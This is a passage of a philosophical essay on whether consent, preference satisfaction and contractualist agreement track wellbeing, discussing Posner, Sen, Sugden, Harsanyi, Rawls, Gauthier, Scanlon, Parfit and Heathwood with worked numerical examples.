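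But valid consent does not require self-regarding aims. If it did, the kidney donor could not have given it. It may not even require people to understand how an act affects their own interests. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* considers adding that requirement and argues that, where a person's interests do affect whether her consent is valid, other explanations account for this better. So a hospital that has obtained valid consent has not thereby shown that the treatment is good for the patient. Even when all five assumptions hold, Ben may be unlucky and fall ill.

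### Pareto improvements and the Kaldor-Hicks test

Economists have their own tests for changes that everyone could accept. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. In both cases, economists usually judge who is better off by people's preferences.

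Suppose a café owner would gain £500 a month by playing live music in his courtyard, and his neighbour would need £300 a month to make up for the noise.

| What happens | Café owner | Neighbour | Pareto improvement? | Passes Kaldor-Hicks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He plays music and pays her £400 | +£100 | +£100 | Yes | Yes |
| He plays music and pays nothing | +£500 | −£300 | No | Yes |

The total gain is £200 whether or not the owner pays his neighbour, but if he pays nothing she bears a real loss, and the fact that he could have paid does not reduce it. Even the Pareto improvement may lack her consent. If he pushes £400 under her door and starts the music without asking, she is better off by her own judgement but has not agreed to it. She could also consent without being compensated, perhaps because they are old friends.

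Adding up money is also a problem if the aim is wellbeing. The neighbour might accept £300 only because she is poor, and a richer woman no more bothered by the noise might refuse anything under £2,000. The café would then fail the Kaldor-Hicks test because of her wealth. Hausman and McPherson call the claim that cost-benefit analysis promotes welfare "tenuous" because analysts take willingness to pay as a sign of preference and then treat satisfied preferences as welfare.

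### Posner's argument from consent

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, thought judges should decide many cases to maximise wealth. By wealth he meant the total value of everything in society, measured by what people would pay for it or would demand to give it up. A judge who followed this rule would allow the café's music even if the owner paid nothing, as long as the two could not easily have bargained. Posner believed that wealth maximisation had a firmer ethical basis than utilitarianism.

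In "Is Wealth a Value?" (1980), Ronald Dworkin challenged the idea that wealth is valuable at all. He imagined Derek, who is poor and sick and would sell a book he loves for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya, who is rich, would pay $3 for it on the off chance that he reads it one day. If a tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, society becomes wealthier by Posner's measure, but Dworkin could not see how it becomes better in any respect.

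Posner therefore needed something besides wealth to explain why his rule was good, and in *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm* (Posner 1980) he appealed to consent. He modelled this consent on a lottery. In his view, someone who buys a ticket without fraud or duress and then loses has consented to the loss, and the chance of winning compensated her in advance.

Posner applied the same reasoning to accident law. Suppose, to use invented figures, that drivers would pay £600 a year for all their insurance under strict liability, where whoever causes an accident pays for it even if he was careful. Under a negligence rule he pays only if he was careless, and the insurance costs £500, including a policy that covers each driver's own injuries. A driver who skips that policy and is then hit by a careful motorist gets nothing. Posner would say that she still consented to the negligence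 rule in the relevant sense, because all drivers, if asked in advance, would have chosen the cheaper system, and the £100 a year difference was her compensation.

Jules Coleman objected to the lottery in "Efficiency, Utility, and Wealth Maximization" (1980). Someone who buys a ticket consents to a risk of losing, which is different from consenting to the loss. She may have no right to complain when she loses, but that is because she freely took a fair risk. The £400 under the neighbour's door illustrates his other point, that compensation is different from consent.

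Dworkin's reply in "Why Efficiency?" (1980) is more damaging. Unlike someone who buys a lottery ticket, the injured driver never agreed to the risk. Posner showed at most that the negligence rule was in her interest before the accident, which does not mean that she agreed to it. He could perhaps accept Coleman's correction and say that he needs only consent to a risk, but if he accepts Dworkin's, he can no longer rest the rule on consent. He would be left with the claim that the rule benefits people in expectation, which is an argument about their interests and much closer to the utilitarianism he wanted to avoid. That claim would also leave out anyone who doesn't gain in expectation, such as a pedestrian who has no car to insure.

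Contractualists also appeal to agreements that nobody has made, but to test whether a principle is justifiable rather than to show that someone has waived a claim. Ng writes in *Posner's Wealth Maximization for Welfare Maximization* that Posner's proposal has not won wide acceptance and that Posner retreated to a more pragmatic position, though the economic analysis of law has become very influential.

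### Liberty against unanimous preference

Posner's difficulty came from agreements that people would have made, whereas Amartya Sen found a conflict between personal liberty and people's actual preferences, even when those preferences are unanimous. A common complaint about majority voting is that it lets busybodies interfere. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) gives the example of a person who wants pink walls when most people in her society would like them to be white. He asked what happens if society protects even a tiny amount of liberty to make such choices.

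Sen imposed three conditions on any rule that ranks social outcomes on the basis of individual preferences. The rule must work whatever people's preferences are. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, it must rank the preferred outcome higher. And for each of at least two people, there must be at least one pair of outcomes that the rule ranks by that person's preference alone. Sen proved that no rule can meet all three conditions and always leave a best outcome to choose.

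His proof is easiest to follow in the case of Mr A and Ms B, which came up earlier as an objection to welfarism. In the 1970 version A is a prude, B is not, and there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either A reads it, or B does, or nobody does. They rank the outcomes as follows:

- **A:** nobody reads it; A reads it; B reads it.
- **B:** A reads it; B reads it; nobody reads it.

The argument takes three steps.

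1. Whether A reads the book or nobody does is A's own business. He prefers that nobody does, so "nobody" ranks above "A reads it".
2. Whether B reads it or nobody does is B's own business. She prefers to read it, so "B reads it" ranks above "nobody".
3. Both of them prefer that A read it rather than B, so "A reads it" ranks above "B reads it".

Each outcome is now worse than another one, so there is no best outcome.

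Two economists, Hillinger and Lapham, accepted the theorem but replied that Sen had misunderstood liberalism. They argued that it contains no general presumption in favour of a person's freedom once her choice affects other people's welfare. Since A minds what B reads, liberalism does not protect B's reading, and the conflict disappears. Sen (1971) answered that liberalism would then defend freedom only when nobody objected. It could not defend privacy or minority rights, where people want protection from others' objections. He called this version an "empty box". His answer seems right, because almost any choice bothers somebody.

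The case looks less paradoxical if we separate consent from preference. A and B may both prefer that A read the book, but this gives nobody permission to make him read it. If they freely agreed that A would read it and B wouldn't, neither would violate the other's rights. Until they agree, each still has the right to decide whether to read it. This suggests that ranking outcomes by preferences leaves out who has agreed to what, which matters to liberals. It doesn't refute Sen's theorem, which is about such rankings.

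### Sugden's opportunities for exchange

The economist Robert Sugden wants people to have opportunities, especially to make exchanges that all parties are willing to make. He would not have economists rank outcomes by wellbeing or preference satisfaction. One of his reasons is evidence that preferences are unstable. Suppose a cafeteria offers cake and fruit, and a diner takes whichever is displayed at the front. A planner who wanted to satisfy her preferences would have to decide which choice shows what she really wants. Behavioural economists often try to work out what people would choose without mistakes or biases. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden argues that most of these economists implicitly assume an "inner rational agent" that has no support in psychology.

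His alternative is to let the diner buy either cake or fruit. If she will pay £3 for the cake and the cafeteria will sell it at that price, they should be able to trade. The same holds tomorrow, when she may want something else. Nobody needs to find out whether she has a consistent ranking or whether cake is good for her.

Sugden justifies this on contractarian grounds. He addresses his recommendations to citizens who might make agreements with one another, not to a benevolent planner who manages their lives. He thinks each citizen has an interest in having more opportunity rather than less. From this perspective, opportunity comes before welfare and before particular ingredients of wellbeing such as health. His proposal therefore does not rely on the constitutive or evidential claims, and it respects actual agreements, whereas Posner relied on imagined ones.

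The principle that everyone would like more opportunity is less helpful when one person's opportunities come at another's expense. A congestion charge gives bus passengers faster journeys but takes away some drivers' chance to cross the city for free, and the principle does not settle whether to introduce the charge. Trade also offers little to someone who has almost nothing to sell.

The other main objection is that people may use their opportunities badly. A man who takes out an expensive loan every payday has an opportunity for voluntary exchange each time, but he may be sinking further into debt. *Taking psychology seriously* makes a related objection based on self-determination theory, a psychological theory of what people need to be motivated and do well, including a sense of autonomy. It calls Sugden's criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient, because the criterion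 draws too little on psychology.

Sugden can reply that the borrower never appointed economists as his guardians. If he wants protection from his future self, he can look for a bank that will agree to refuse him credit, and that arrangement is one more opportunity. This is a fair answer for someone who occasionally regrets a choice, but it is weaker if the borrower does not understand the interest rate, or if the lender has worked to create the craving for money that its loans satisfy. Such a loan may be a voluntary exchange on Sugden's view, but unless the borrower has information and acceptable alternatives, there is little reason to expect it to improve his life.

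## What contractualists agree about: preferences, wellbeing or reasons

Contractualists hold that moral principles are justified if people could agree to them under suitable conditions. They disagree over what people care about in the imagined agreement, which affects what those people would agree to.

Suppose a government must choose between two policies that affect three people. Policy A gives them 10, 10 and 1, and policy B gives each of them 6. If we take the figures at face value and assume that everyone would get 0 without an agreement, four theories would compare the policies as follows.

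| Theory | What it compares | Policy A | Policy B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's impartial observer | The average | 7 | 6 | A |
| Rawls's parties | What the worst-off person gets | 1 | 6 | B |
| Gauthier's bargainers | The largest share of a possible gain that anyone gives up | 5/6 | 2/5 | B |
| Scanlon's test, in a simple form | The largest loss to any one person | 5 | 4 | B |

The last three theories agree here partly because of the numbers chosen. If policy A gave the third person 3 instead of 1, she would lose only 3 under A, while each of the others would still lose 4 under B. Scanlon's test would then favour A, but Rawls's parties would still choose B. The theories also differ on what the figures measure.

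### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi thought that a moral judgement is what someone would prefer if she had an equal chance of being anybody. His observer doesn't negotiate with anyone, so he is a contractualist only in a loose sense. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. One prospect is morally at least as good as another if and only if a rational and sympathetic observer, with an equal chance of taking anyone's place, would like it at least as much.
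2. When the observer imagines taking a person's place, she takes on that person's tastes as well. What she would then prefer is what is better for that person.
3. She follows expected utility theory. She gives each outcome a number, multiplies it by its probability and adds up the results.
4. Since she is equally likely to be anyone, she chooses the option with the highest average utility.

For her, policy A offers a two-thirds chance of 10 and a one-third chance of 1, while policy B guarantees 6.

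The economist William Vickrey had published a similar idea in 1945, but his observer kept her own tastes and was ignorant only of her income. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, thinks Harsanyi's version is deeper, because someone who judges every life by her own tastes has not really set aside her own point of view. But Harsanyi's observer has the harder task of comparing the lives of people with different tastes. If Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries, the observer has to decide whether being Ann with an apple is better than being Bob with a strawberry. Two observers might disagree about this and so add up utilities differently. Harsanyi has to assume that all observers make these comparisons alike, and Mongin finds no adequate defence of that assumption. He also doubts that complete ignorance about who you are gives you an equal chance of being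 each person. He concludes that the theorem does not fully derive utilitarianism from impartiality.

Even if every observer agreed, high average utility need not mean high average wellbeing, because the observer's utilities also reflect her attitude to risk. Suppose the figures in the example are amounts of wellbeing and her utility is the square root of wellbeing. Policy A then has an average utility of 2.44 and policy B has 2.45, so she chooses B. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make the same point about Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which doesn't involve an observer. If utility rises in a straight line with wellbeing, the result is utilitarianism. If it rises more and more slowly, as a square root does, the result is prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off.

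Harsanyi therefore needs a theory of risk, and Bernoulli's hypothesis is the one that would give him utilitarianism. It holds that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another just when its expected wellbeing is at least as high. This implies that a 50–50 gamble between doubling your wellbeing and losing all of it is as good for you as keeping what you have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit that John Broome, a philosopher who has developed Harsanyi's work, finds the hypothesis implausible at first sight. They suggest an indirect argument for it: Harsanyi's premises, together with impartiality, imply that everyone must have the same attitude to risk, and neutrality stands out among the possible attitudes because it is symmetrical. But symmetry is a fairly weak reason to accept that the gamble is as good for you as keeping what you have.

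Step 2 also assumes a close connection between a person's preferences and her good. If Ann's tastes are bad for her, an observer who adopts them will make the same mistakes as Ann.

### Rawls's parties and primary goods

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls also asked people to choose without knowing who they were. These people, whom he called the parties, choose principles for a society's main institutions, not for the whole of morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism gives this as one of the main differences between Rawls and Scanlon. Rawls's argument would apply to policies A and B only if they were something like rival economic systems.

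The parties do not know their class, their talents or what they value in life. *Rawls's Instrumentalism* describes them as rational about means, free from envy and uninterested in how well the others do. Each wants to advance her own idea of a good life but does not know what it is. Rawls solved this problem with primary goods, which are useful in almost any plan of life. They include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Each party wants more of them.

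Rawls rejected Harsanyi's lottery because he saw no objective grounds for assuming an equal chance of being anybody (quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College, 2022). The parties cannot estimate the odds, some outcomes might be intolerable, and they will have to live with their choice, so Rawls argued that they would judge each option by its worst outcome, a rule called maximin. They would choose equal basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, and then the difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if they do the most good for the least advantaged.

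Harsanyi thought maximin was an absurd rule for decisions. He imagined someone choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Under maximin, she should take the dull job because the flight to Chicago might crash. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, also complained that Rawls's theory would discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone with good fortune, including health or talent. If one policy gave three people 1,000, 1,000 and 1, and another gave each of them 1.1, the second would be better under maximin. Rawls replied that he had never meant maximin to apply to everyday decisions such as which job to take. This answers the case of the flight, but it doesn't explain why institutions should give up so much to raise the lowest share by a tenth of a unit.

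Even if the parties would choose as Rawls said, the worst-off person in his theory is the one with the fewest primary goods, who may not have the lowest wellbeing. Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, points out that one life can be much happier and more successful than another with the same primary goods. Rawls accepted this. In his chapter of Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he described one person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. On equal incomes, the second person will be less satisfied, but Rawls thought this gave that person no claim to more money, because citizens are responsible for fitting their aims to a fair share of resources.

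Rawls's conclusion would support one about wellbeing only if people with similar primary goods lived about equally well. Sen's disabled person, who gets less out of any given income than others do, is a counterexample.

### Gauthier's bargainers

Rawls's parties have nothing to bargain over, because the veil of ignorance puts them all in the same position. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier instead asked which rules rational people would accept if they knew who they were and each wanted to satisfy her own preferences as far as possible.

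Gauthier held that what is valuable to a person is the satisfaction of her considered preferences, which she expresses in both her words and her choices and which survive experience and reflection. These preferences need not be selfish, but when people bargain, they set aside any concern for the other participants. This protects someone like Desdemona, who would otherwise get less cake because she is generous.

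The bargain has these steps:

1. Work out what each person would have without an agreement, leaving out anything she got by making the others worse off. A robber cannot bargain with what he stole.
2. Find the most each person could get from cooperating while nobody else does worse than in step 1.
3. For each possible agreement, calculate the share of her possible gain that each person gives up. If she would have *u*₀ without an agreement, could get at most *u**, and actually gets *u*, the share is (*u** − *u*) / (*u** − *u*₀).
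4. Choose the agreement that makes the largest such share as small as possible.

Gauthier argued that keeping the agreement is then rational, because people disposed to keep fair bargains get more chances to cooperate.

Suppose A and B are the only options in the example and nobody may draw lots between them. Under A, the third person gives up 5 of a possible gain of 6, while under B each of the others gives up 4 of a possible 10. If we multiply all the third person's figures by 100, she still gives up 5/6 of her possible gain under A. Gauthier therefore doesn't need to compare one person's utility with another's. Harsanyi does, because the same multiplication would change the averages to 40 for A and 204 for B, which reverses his verdict.

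This is a technical advantage, but the formula makes the result depend on bargaining power. Suppose the first two people could each get 5.5 without any agreement. Under B, each would then give up 4 of a possible gain of 4.5, or 8/9, which is more than 5/6. Gauthier's rule would switch to A, and the third person would get 1 instead of 6 because the others need her less. The bargain doesn't protect people who have nothing to offer, and Gauthier admitted this about people with severe disabilities.

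Anyone who wanted the bargain to promote wellbeing would need to claim either that satisfying people's considered preferences constitutes their wellbeing or that those preferences are evidence of what is good for them. They would also need to bring back comparisons between people and give a reason to include those who cannot contribute.

### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

Scanlon's contractualism relies on justification rather than bargaining. It holds that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People applying this test know who they are, but they look for principles that others with the same aim could also accept.

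We test a principle by comparing the objections people in different positions would have to living under it with the objections to the alternatives. It fails if somebody's objection to it is stronger than anyone's objection to some alternative. Scanlon compared objections one person at a time, so the two people who each lose 4 under policy B may not add their losses together to outweigh the third person's loss of 5.

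The size of a loss is only a rough guide to the strength of an objection, even when we know exactly how much each person wants something. Suppose the figures measure preference satisfaction, and the third person is Scanlon's man who would forgo a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Under policy A he might get 1 because he does not have enough to eat. Or he might eat well but get 1 because he cannot afford the monument he wants so badly. The figures are 10, 10 and 1 in both cases, so every rule in the table gives the same result. But most of us would think he had a much stronger objection to A if he was hungry.

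In "Preference and Urgency", Scanlon called a standard for comparing such claims subjective if it relied only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. Using informed preferences wouldn't necessarily help, since the man may fully understand nutrition and still want the monument more. The problem also arises outside utilitarianism. Scanlon noted that any moral theory needs a way to compare people's benefits and sacrifices unless it starts from rights that it does not have to defend, and that Rawls's argument depends on such comparisons too.

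An objective standard needs a justification. Scanlon considered the possibility that some interests are more important than others, whatever anyone wants. He also considered a more modest view, on which people construct the standard for moral argument because their preferences differ and they need a basis for comparison that all of them can accept. The modest view fits contractualism well, and it resembles the proposal in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) that AI systems should follow standards negotiated by the people they affect. But it also most obviously risks circularity, because if we use urgency to decide which agreements are reasonable, we cannot simply appeal to a reasonable agreement to decide what is urgent.

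Preferences can still matter in the monument case. If the man is entitled to a certain income, he may choose to spend it on stone for the monument and live on bread.

### Is wellbeing a master value?

Scanlon also rejected using figures that measure wellbeing instead of preferences, at least as a general account of what makes objections strong. On that account, the hungry man has the stronger objection because hunger is worse for him. Scanlon argued in his 1996 lecture, and again in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), that wellbeing is not a "master value" that explains why everything else is valuable.

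Scanlon accepted that some lives go better than others for the people living them. He counted enjoyment, success in worthwhile aims, and goods such as friendship as parts of wellbeing, but he denied that these things are good *because* they contribute to it. A mathematician's life may go better if she makes progress on a deep problem, but she works on it because the problem is worth solving. Her success improves her life only because her aim was worthwhile. Scanlon therefore called wellbeing an "inclusive good", meaning that it consists of things that are good in their own right.

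Scanlon thought that the mathematician herself has little need to work out where her wellbeing ends and her other concerns begin. The same is true of someone helping her family. If she loves them, a loss to them will feel like a loss to her, but she doesn't need to calculate how much of the benefit of helping them is hers. The boundary matters more to somebody who wants to benefit another person, though even then it may not be decisive. Scanlon thought a friend might have reason to help someone become a labour organiser even if that career would make the organiser's life go worse.

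Scanlon argued that people can have reasons other than wellbeing to reject a moral principle. Suppose a town bars one ethnic group from serving on juries. A member of the group who would have found jury service tedious may be better off without it, but she can still object to a rule that treats her as unfit to serve.

Scanlon also pointed out that a person's wellbeing depends heavily on her aims, which we do not know when we choose principles for people in general. We could adopt a principle of promoting everyone's wellbeing, whatever their aims, or we could protect particular things that people have reason to want, such as the primary goods. To choose between these approaches, we have to decide who should bear the burden of a person's aims, which is already a moral question. Wellbeing therefore cannot be a morally neutral starting point for deriving the principles.

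The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends wellbeing against several of these arguments. Scanlon said that it would be odd to explain why you listen to music by adding that enjoyment makes your life better. The entry replies that this sounds odd only because everyone already knows it, and that it would make sense to say it to an ascetic who thought enjoyment worthless. People also seem to use the idea of wellbeing when they decide whether a significant achievement would be worth years of discomfort, or whether to take a well-paid job far from their friends.

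Scanlon argued that giving up present comfort for one's own future health still feels like a sacrifice, so wellbeing is not a special area in which gains cancel losses. The entry responds that giving blood feels like a sacrifice, but going to the dentist feels like weighing one pain against another. Scanlon also doubted that we owe other people a general duty of benevolence, as opposed to specific duties such as relieving pain. The entry answers that someone who cannot fulfil all her specific duties has to compare the benefits she could provide, which requires a notion of wellbeing.

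These are good reasons to keep the concept, but they don't show that every reasonable objection to a principle is about wellbeing, as a welfarist needs to show. A welfarist could say that the woman barred from juries is worse off because it is bad for her to be treated as an inferior, whether or not she minds. But this seems to count her as worse off because she has been wronged, in which case her lower wellbeing cannot explain what the wrong was.

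### Parfit's argument for convergence

Contractualists who start from reasons may still end up judging principles by their consequences. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the best version of Kant's ethics, Scanlon's contractualism and rule consequentialism all support the same principles. Rule consequentialists hold that we should follow the rules whose general acceptance would make things go best. The main argument runs roughly as follows:

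1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for all people to accept.
2. People can rationally choose whatever they have sufficient reason to choose, and their reasons do not depend only on their desires.
3. There are some principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best, and everyone has the strongest impartial reasons to choose these.
4. Nobody has personal reasons that decisively outweigh these impartial reasons.
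5. There are no significantly different principles that everyone could rationally choose.
6. So everyone ought to follow the principles that would make things go best.

To get from here to Scanlon's view, we need a further premise, that the principles everyone could rationally choose are also the ones nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon's ban on adding up people's objections makes this harder to believe. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) imagines a principle requiring doctors to give one person 20 more years of life instead of giving 5 more years to each of a thousand others. He argues that the thousand could reasonably reject it, because together they would lose 5,000 years. He also wanted Scanlon to let people object to a principle because it would make outcomes impersonally worse. Both changes would make convergence much easier to believe, but Scanlon would give up much of what distinguished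 him from consequentialists. In the three-person example, adding the losses would change his verdict from B to A.

Parfit's conclusion also isn't about wellbeing unless we add welfarism. He took the best outcome to be the one everyone has most impartial reason to want, and which outcome that is could depend on fairness as well as on how well people's lives go.

Much of the argument depends on step 4. If principles that led to policy A would make things go best, the third person must be able to choose them rationally, even though they leave her with 1 instead of 6. Parfit thought this was possible because personal and impartial reasons are hard to compare precisely. Someone could rationally choose either to give up her life to save several strangers or to save herself.

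That is plausible when the person choosing bears the burden, but less plausible when her child does. Suppose the best principles required a mother to let her daughter drown so that a lifeboat could reach two strangers. She might have decisive reason not to choose those principles. Step 4 would then be false, and there might be no principles that everyone could rationally choose. Parfit could answer that the best principles would let parents save their own children, since a world where parents felt no special loyalty to their children would be much worse. This answer deals with the case of two strangers, but if the lifeboat could reach two thousand, the best principles might well require her to let it save them instead. It is still hard to see why she would have sufficient reason to choose those principles.

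## Whether wellbeing consists in getting what one prefers

Harsanyi's observer assumes that whatever Ann would prefer is better for her. This is the constitutive claim, and philosophers have offered counterexamples to it since at least the 1970s. Its defenders have replies to most of them, but a reply that answers one counterexample can make the theory vulnerable to another.

### Actual, informed and ideal versions

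Preference theories say that a person's wellbeing consists in the satisfaction of her preferences, and Fumagalli sorts them by which preferences they count. The actual version counts the preferences she has when she chooses, even if they rest on mistakes. The informed version counts her informed preferences, even if she still lacks some information and is partly inconsistent, while the ideal version counts only her ideal ones.

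The actual-preference version is the easiest to state exactly. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) defends a form that counts only basic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. Each satisfied basic desire is good in itself for the person, each frustrated one is bad in itself, and stronger desires count for more. If *s*ᵢ is the strength of desire *i*, and *d*ᵢ is +1 when the desire is satisfied and −1 when it is frustrated, the wellbeing in a life is *W* = Σ *s*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

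The restriction to basic desires deals with some easy counterexamples. A skier may want snow in the mountains only because she has a trip booked. If she cancels the trip and it then snows, she gets what she wanted but gains nothing.

### Why people find the theory attractive

Peter Railton thought that what is good for a person must connect with something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that we could benefit a man by giving him things that don't appeal to him and never will. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, mentions that Freud refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be euphoric but confused. A preference theorist can say that Freud's life went better because it went as he preferred, whereas a hedonist who cares only about how pleasant experiences are has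 to say that he chose badly.

Preference theorists can also explain the appeal of objective lists. Almost everyone wants friendship and knowledge, so on a preference theory almost everyone benefits from them. Heathwood thinks it at least as plausible that someone with no interest in either would get no benefit from them as that she would.

The theory also appeals to people who dislike paternalism. Suppose a man buys a vacuum-powered haircutting device after watching an infomercial, and is still pleased with it when it arrives. Heathwood counts him as better off, even if the device is silly. This removes a common excuse for interfering with him, that other people know better what is worth wanting.

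Economists also like the theory because they can represent a consistent set of preferences by a utility function and then do mathematics with it. In 1926 F. P. Ramsey, one of the founders of decision theory, defined "goods" as the things a person ultimately desires. This definition was convenient and may help to explain why the theory is so popular, but it gives us no reason to believe the constitutive claim.

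### Preferences that rest on false beliefs

A thirsty man wants to drink from a river, not knowing that the water is polluted and will make him ill. Drinking would satisfy his desire but would be bad for him. Defenders of the preference view usually respond by counting only informed preferences, since he would not want the water if he knew it was polluted.

Heathwood thinks this change is unnecessary. He distinguishes what is good in itself for someone from what is good for him all things considered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the man's thirst has a strength of 6, his desire to feel well 5 and his desire to go hiking the next day 4. His total is 6 − 5 − 4 = −3 if he drinks and −6 + 5 + 4 = 3 if he doesn't. The drink is harmful because satisfying one desire frustrates others that together outweigh it. The actual version gives this result without appealing to what he would want if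 he knew more.

It still follows that quenching his thirst was good in itself. To test whether this is plausible, Heathwood compares the two lives only up to a few minutes after the drink, before the illness begins. The life without the parched throat does seem better as far as it goes. Heathwood gives the same answer about someone who wants to avoid the dentist's drill even though he knows he will get toothache.

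I think most readers would agree that this reply succeeds when the harm later leads to frustration or makes the person miss out on satisfactions. But it relies on adding up desires over time, and the total can rise for the wrong reasons. If the pollutant had replaced the man's old desires with strong new ones that were easy to satisfy, his total might have gone up.

### Parfit's addictive drug

Parfit imagines offering to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injections are pleasant or painful in themselves, but the desire becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

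Suppose your desire for the injection has a strength of 9 and your desire not to be an addict has a strength of 2. As an addict you score 9 − 2 = 7 a day from these desires, and without the drug you score 2. The theory therefore implies that you are better off if Parfit makes you an addict, which few people would believe.

A preference theory of wellbeing might ignore desires that a person would rather not have. Parfit replies that someone in severe pain intensely wants to be out of that state, and would rather not have this desire either, because the state would not be painful if he did not mind it. The revised theory would then imply that severe pain isn't bad for him. It would also leave out people who never think about their own desires, and Heathwood points out that their lives are not all worthless.

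A better reply uses the distinction, from the case of the dying patient, between genuine attraction to something and a mere disposition to get it. Parfit's addict is disposed to take the drug, but nothing about it seems to appeal to him. If Heathwood is right that only genuine attraction counts, the injections do him no good. If they did appeal to him, he would be more like someone who looks forward to her coffee every morning, and it would be less obvious that he gained nothing. The drawback of this reply is that choices become weaker evidence of wellbeing, because an observer would see both the addict and the coffee drinker getting what they went for.

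### Preferences about a whole life

Parfit's solution was to count only global preferences, which are about one's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become addicted to the drug, and you would still have that preference after becoming addicted, so on this view the drug makes your life worse.

He also thought that global preferences gave a better answer when we compare a very long, dull life with a shorter, excellent one. Suppose an excellent year is worth 100 and a dull year, barely worth living, is worth 1. If we add up satisfactions, 5,001 dull years are better for you than 50 excellent ones. Most of us would prefer the 50 excellent years, and on the global version that preference makes them the better life for us.

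The philosopher Michael Plant argues that this version is the same as a theory more familiar from the social sciences, that wellbeing consists in life satisfaction, a person's own judgement of how her life is going overall. He says that to make this judgement she has to compare her life with the life she wants, which is also how we would find out whether her global preferences are satisfied.

One objection is that life satisfaction is a state of mind, while the satisfaction of a preference is a fact about the world. A woman who wants a faithful husband may be content with her marriage because she doesn't know that he is unfaithful. Plant answers that each theory has some versions that depend only on the person's state of mind and others that also depend on the facts. Some desire theorists require only that a person believe she is getting what she wants, while L. W. Sumner, who defends a life-satisfaction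 theory, denies that someone is doing well if she is satisfied only because she is misinformed. The comparison is fair only between versions of the same kind.

Plant rejects the combined theory for two reasons. First, it implies that hurting a dog would not reduce the dog's wellbeing, because a dog cannot assess its life as a whole. Restricting the theory to humans would not help much, because at some point in our evolution a parent and child with nearly the same minds would have had entirely different kinds of good. Second, the theory implies that a person could make her life go perfectly just by deciding to judge that it was going perfectly.

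The objection about dogs is powerful against both life-satisfaction theories and desire theories. The other objection is more damaging to life-satisfaction theories. A childless man might be able to decide that his life deserves 10 out of 10, but he can't simply decide to stop wanting children. If so, judging and wanting are different attitudes, and Plant is too quick to treat the two theories as one.

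### Preferences no longer held

Suppose a man spends years wanting to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but when the day comes he is terrified and no longer wants to go. If we counted all his past desires, jumping could be good for him because he had wanted it so strongly for so long, and that seems wrong.

On Heathwood's view, getting what you want benefits you only if you still want it when you get it, so a man gains nothing from a jump he has stopped wanting. On this view, people also gain nothing from owning a gadget if they lose interest in it as soon as they own it.

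The requirement has awkward results when people care about the past. If the man stays at home and regrets it for years, perhaps he should have forced himself to jump. To allow for this, a theorist could count desires about the present and past but not the future. Heathwood's suggested reason for the asymmetry is that we can often be aware that a desire about the present or past is satisfied, but can't now experience the satisfaction of a desire about the future. The wishes of the dead are also difficult. We usually respect what someone wanted done with her body, though it isn't clear that we do this for her benefit.

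Preferences can also depend on the choice. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, when he would regret neither choice. If we judged each evening only by the preferences he would have after choosing it, each would count as better than the other. He proposes comparing how strong those preferences would be. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed at home, *King Lear* gives him the better evening. This is sensible, but, as with Overvold's father, it requires knowing what a person would have wanted if he had chosen differently.

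### Whether the object or the satisfaction is good

Suppose a woman called Evangeline wants to meet the actor William Shatner, and does. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, distinguishes two views of what is good for her. On the object view, the meeting is good for her because she wants it. On the combo view, the combination of wanting to meet him and meeting him is good for her.

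The two views can agree about how well off Evangeline is, but they explain it differently. On the combo view, the combination is good for her whatever she thinks of it. She may never have thought about it at all, because what she cares about is meeting Shatner. Van Weelden argues that the combo view is therefore an objective list theory with a single item, desire satisfaction.

He prefers the object view, and he seems right that it fits better with Railton's idea that a person's good has to appeal to her. Heathwood can't rely on that idea as easily, because his 2005 theory is a combo view. But the object view does not solve the problem of the drug. If wanting something is enough to make it good for you, then Parfit has made the injection good for you by making you want it.

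### The stranger who recovers

Parfit's case of the sick stranger looks even more puzzling on the object view. The recovery is clearly good for the stranger, but it is unclear why it would be good for a man who hoped for it and never hears of it.

Parfit's "Success Theory" counts only desires about one's own life. He illustrates it with an exile who will never learn what happens to his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, the exile's life is no worse. But if their lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, his life is worse, because he badly wanted to be a successful parent. Parfit thinks this is true even if their troubles begin after his death. The case of a devoted fan whose team wins is a problem for this theory, as it is for Overvold's restriction.

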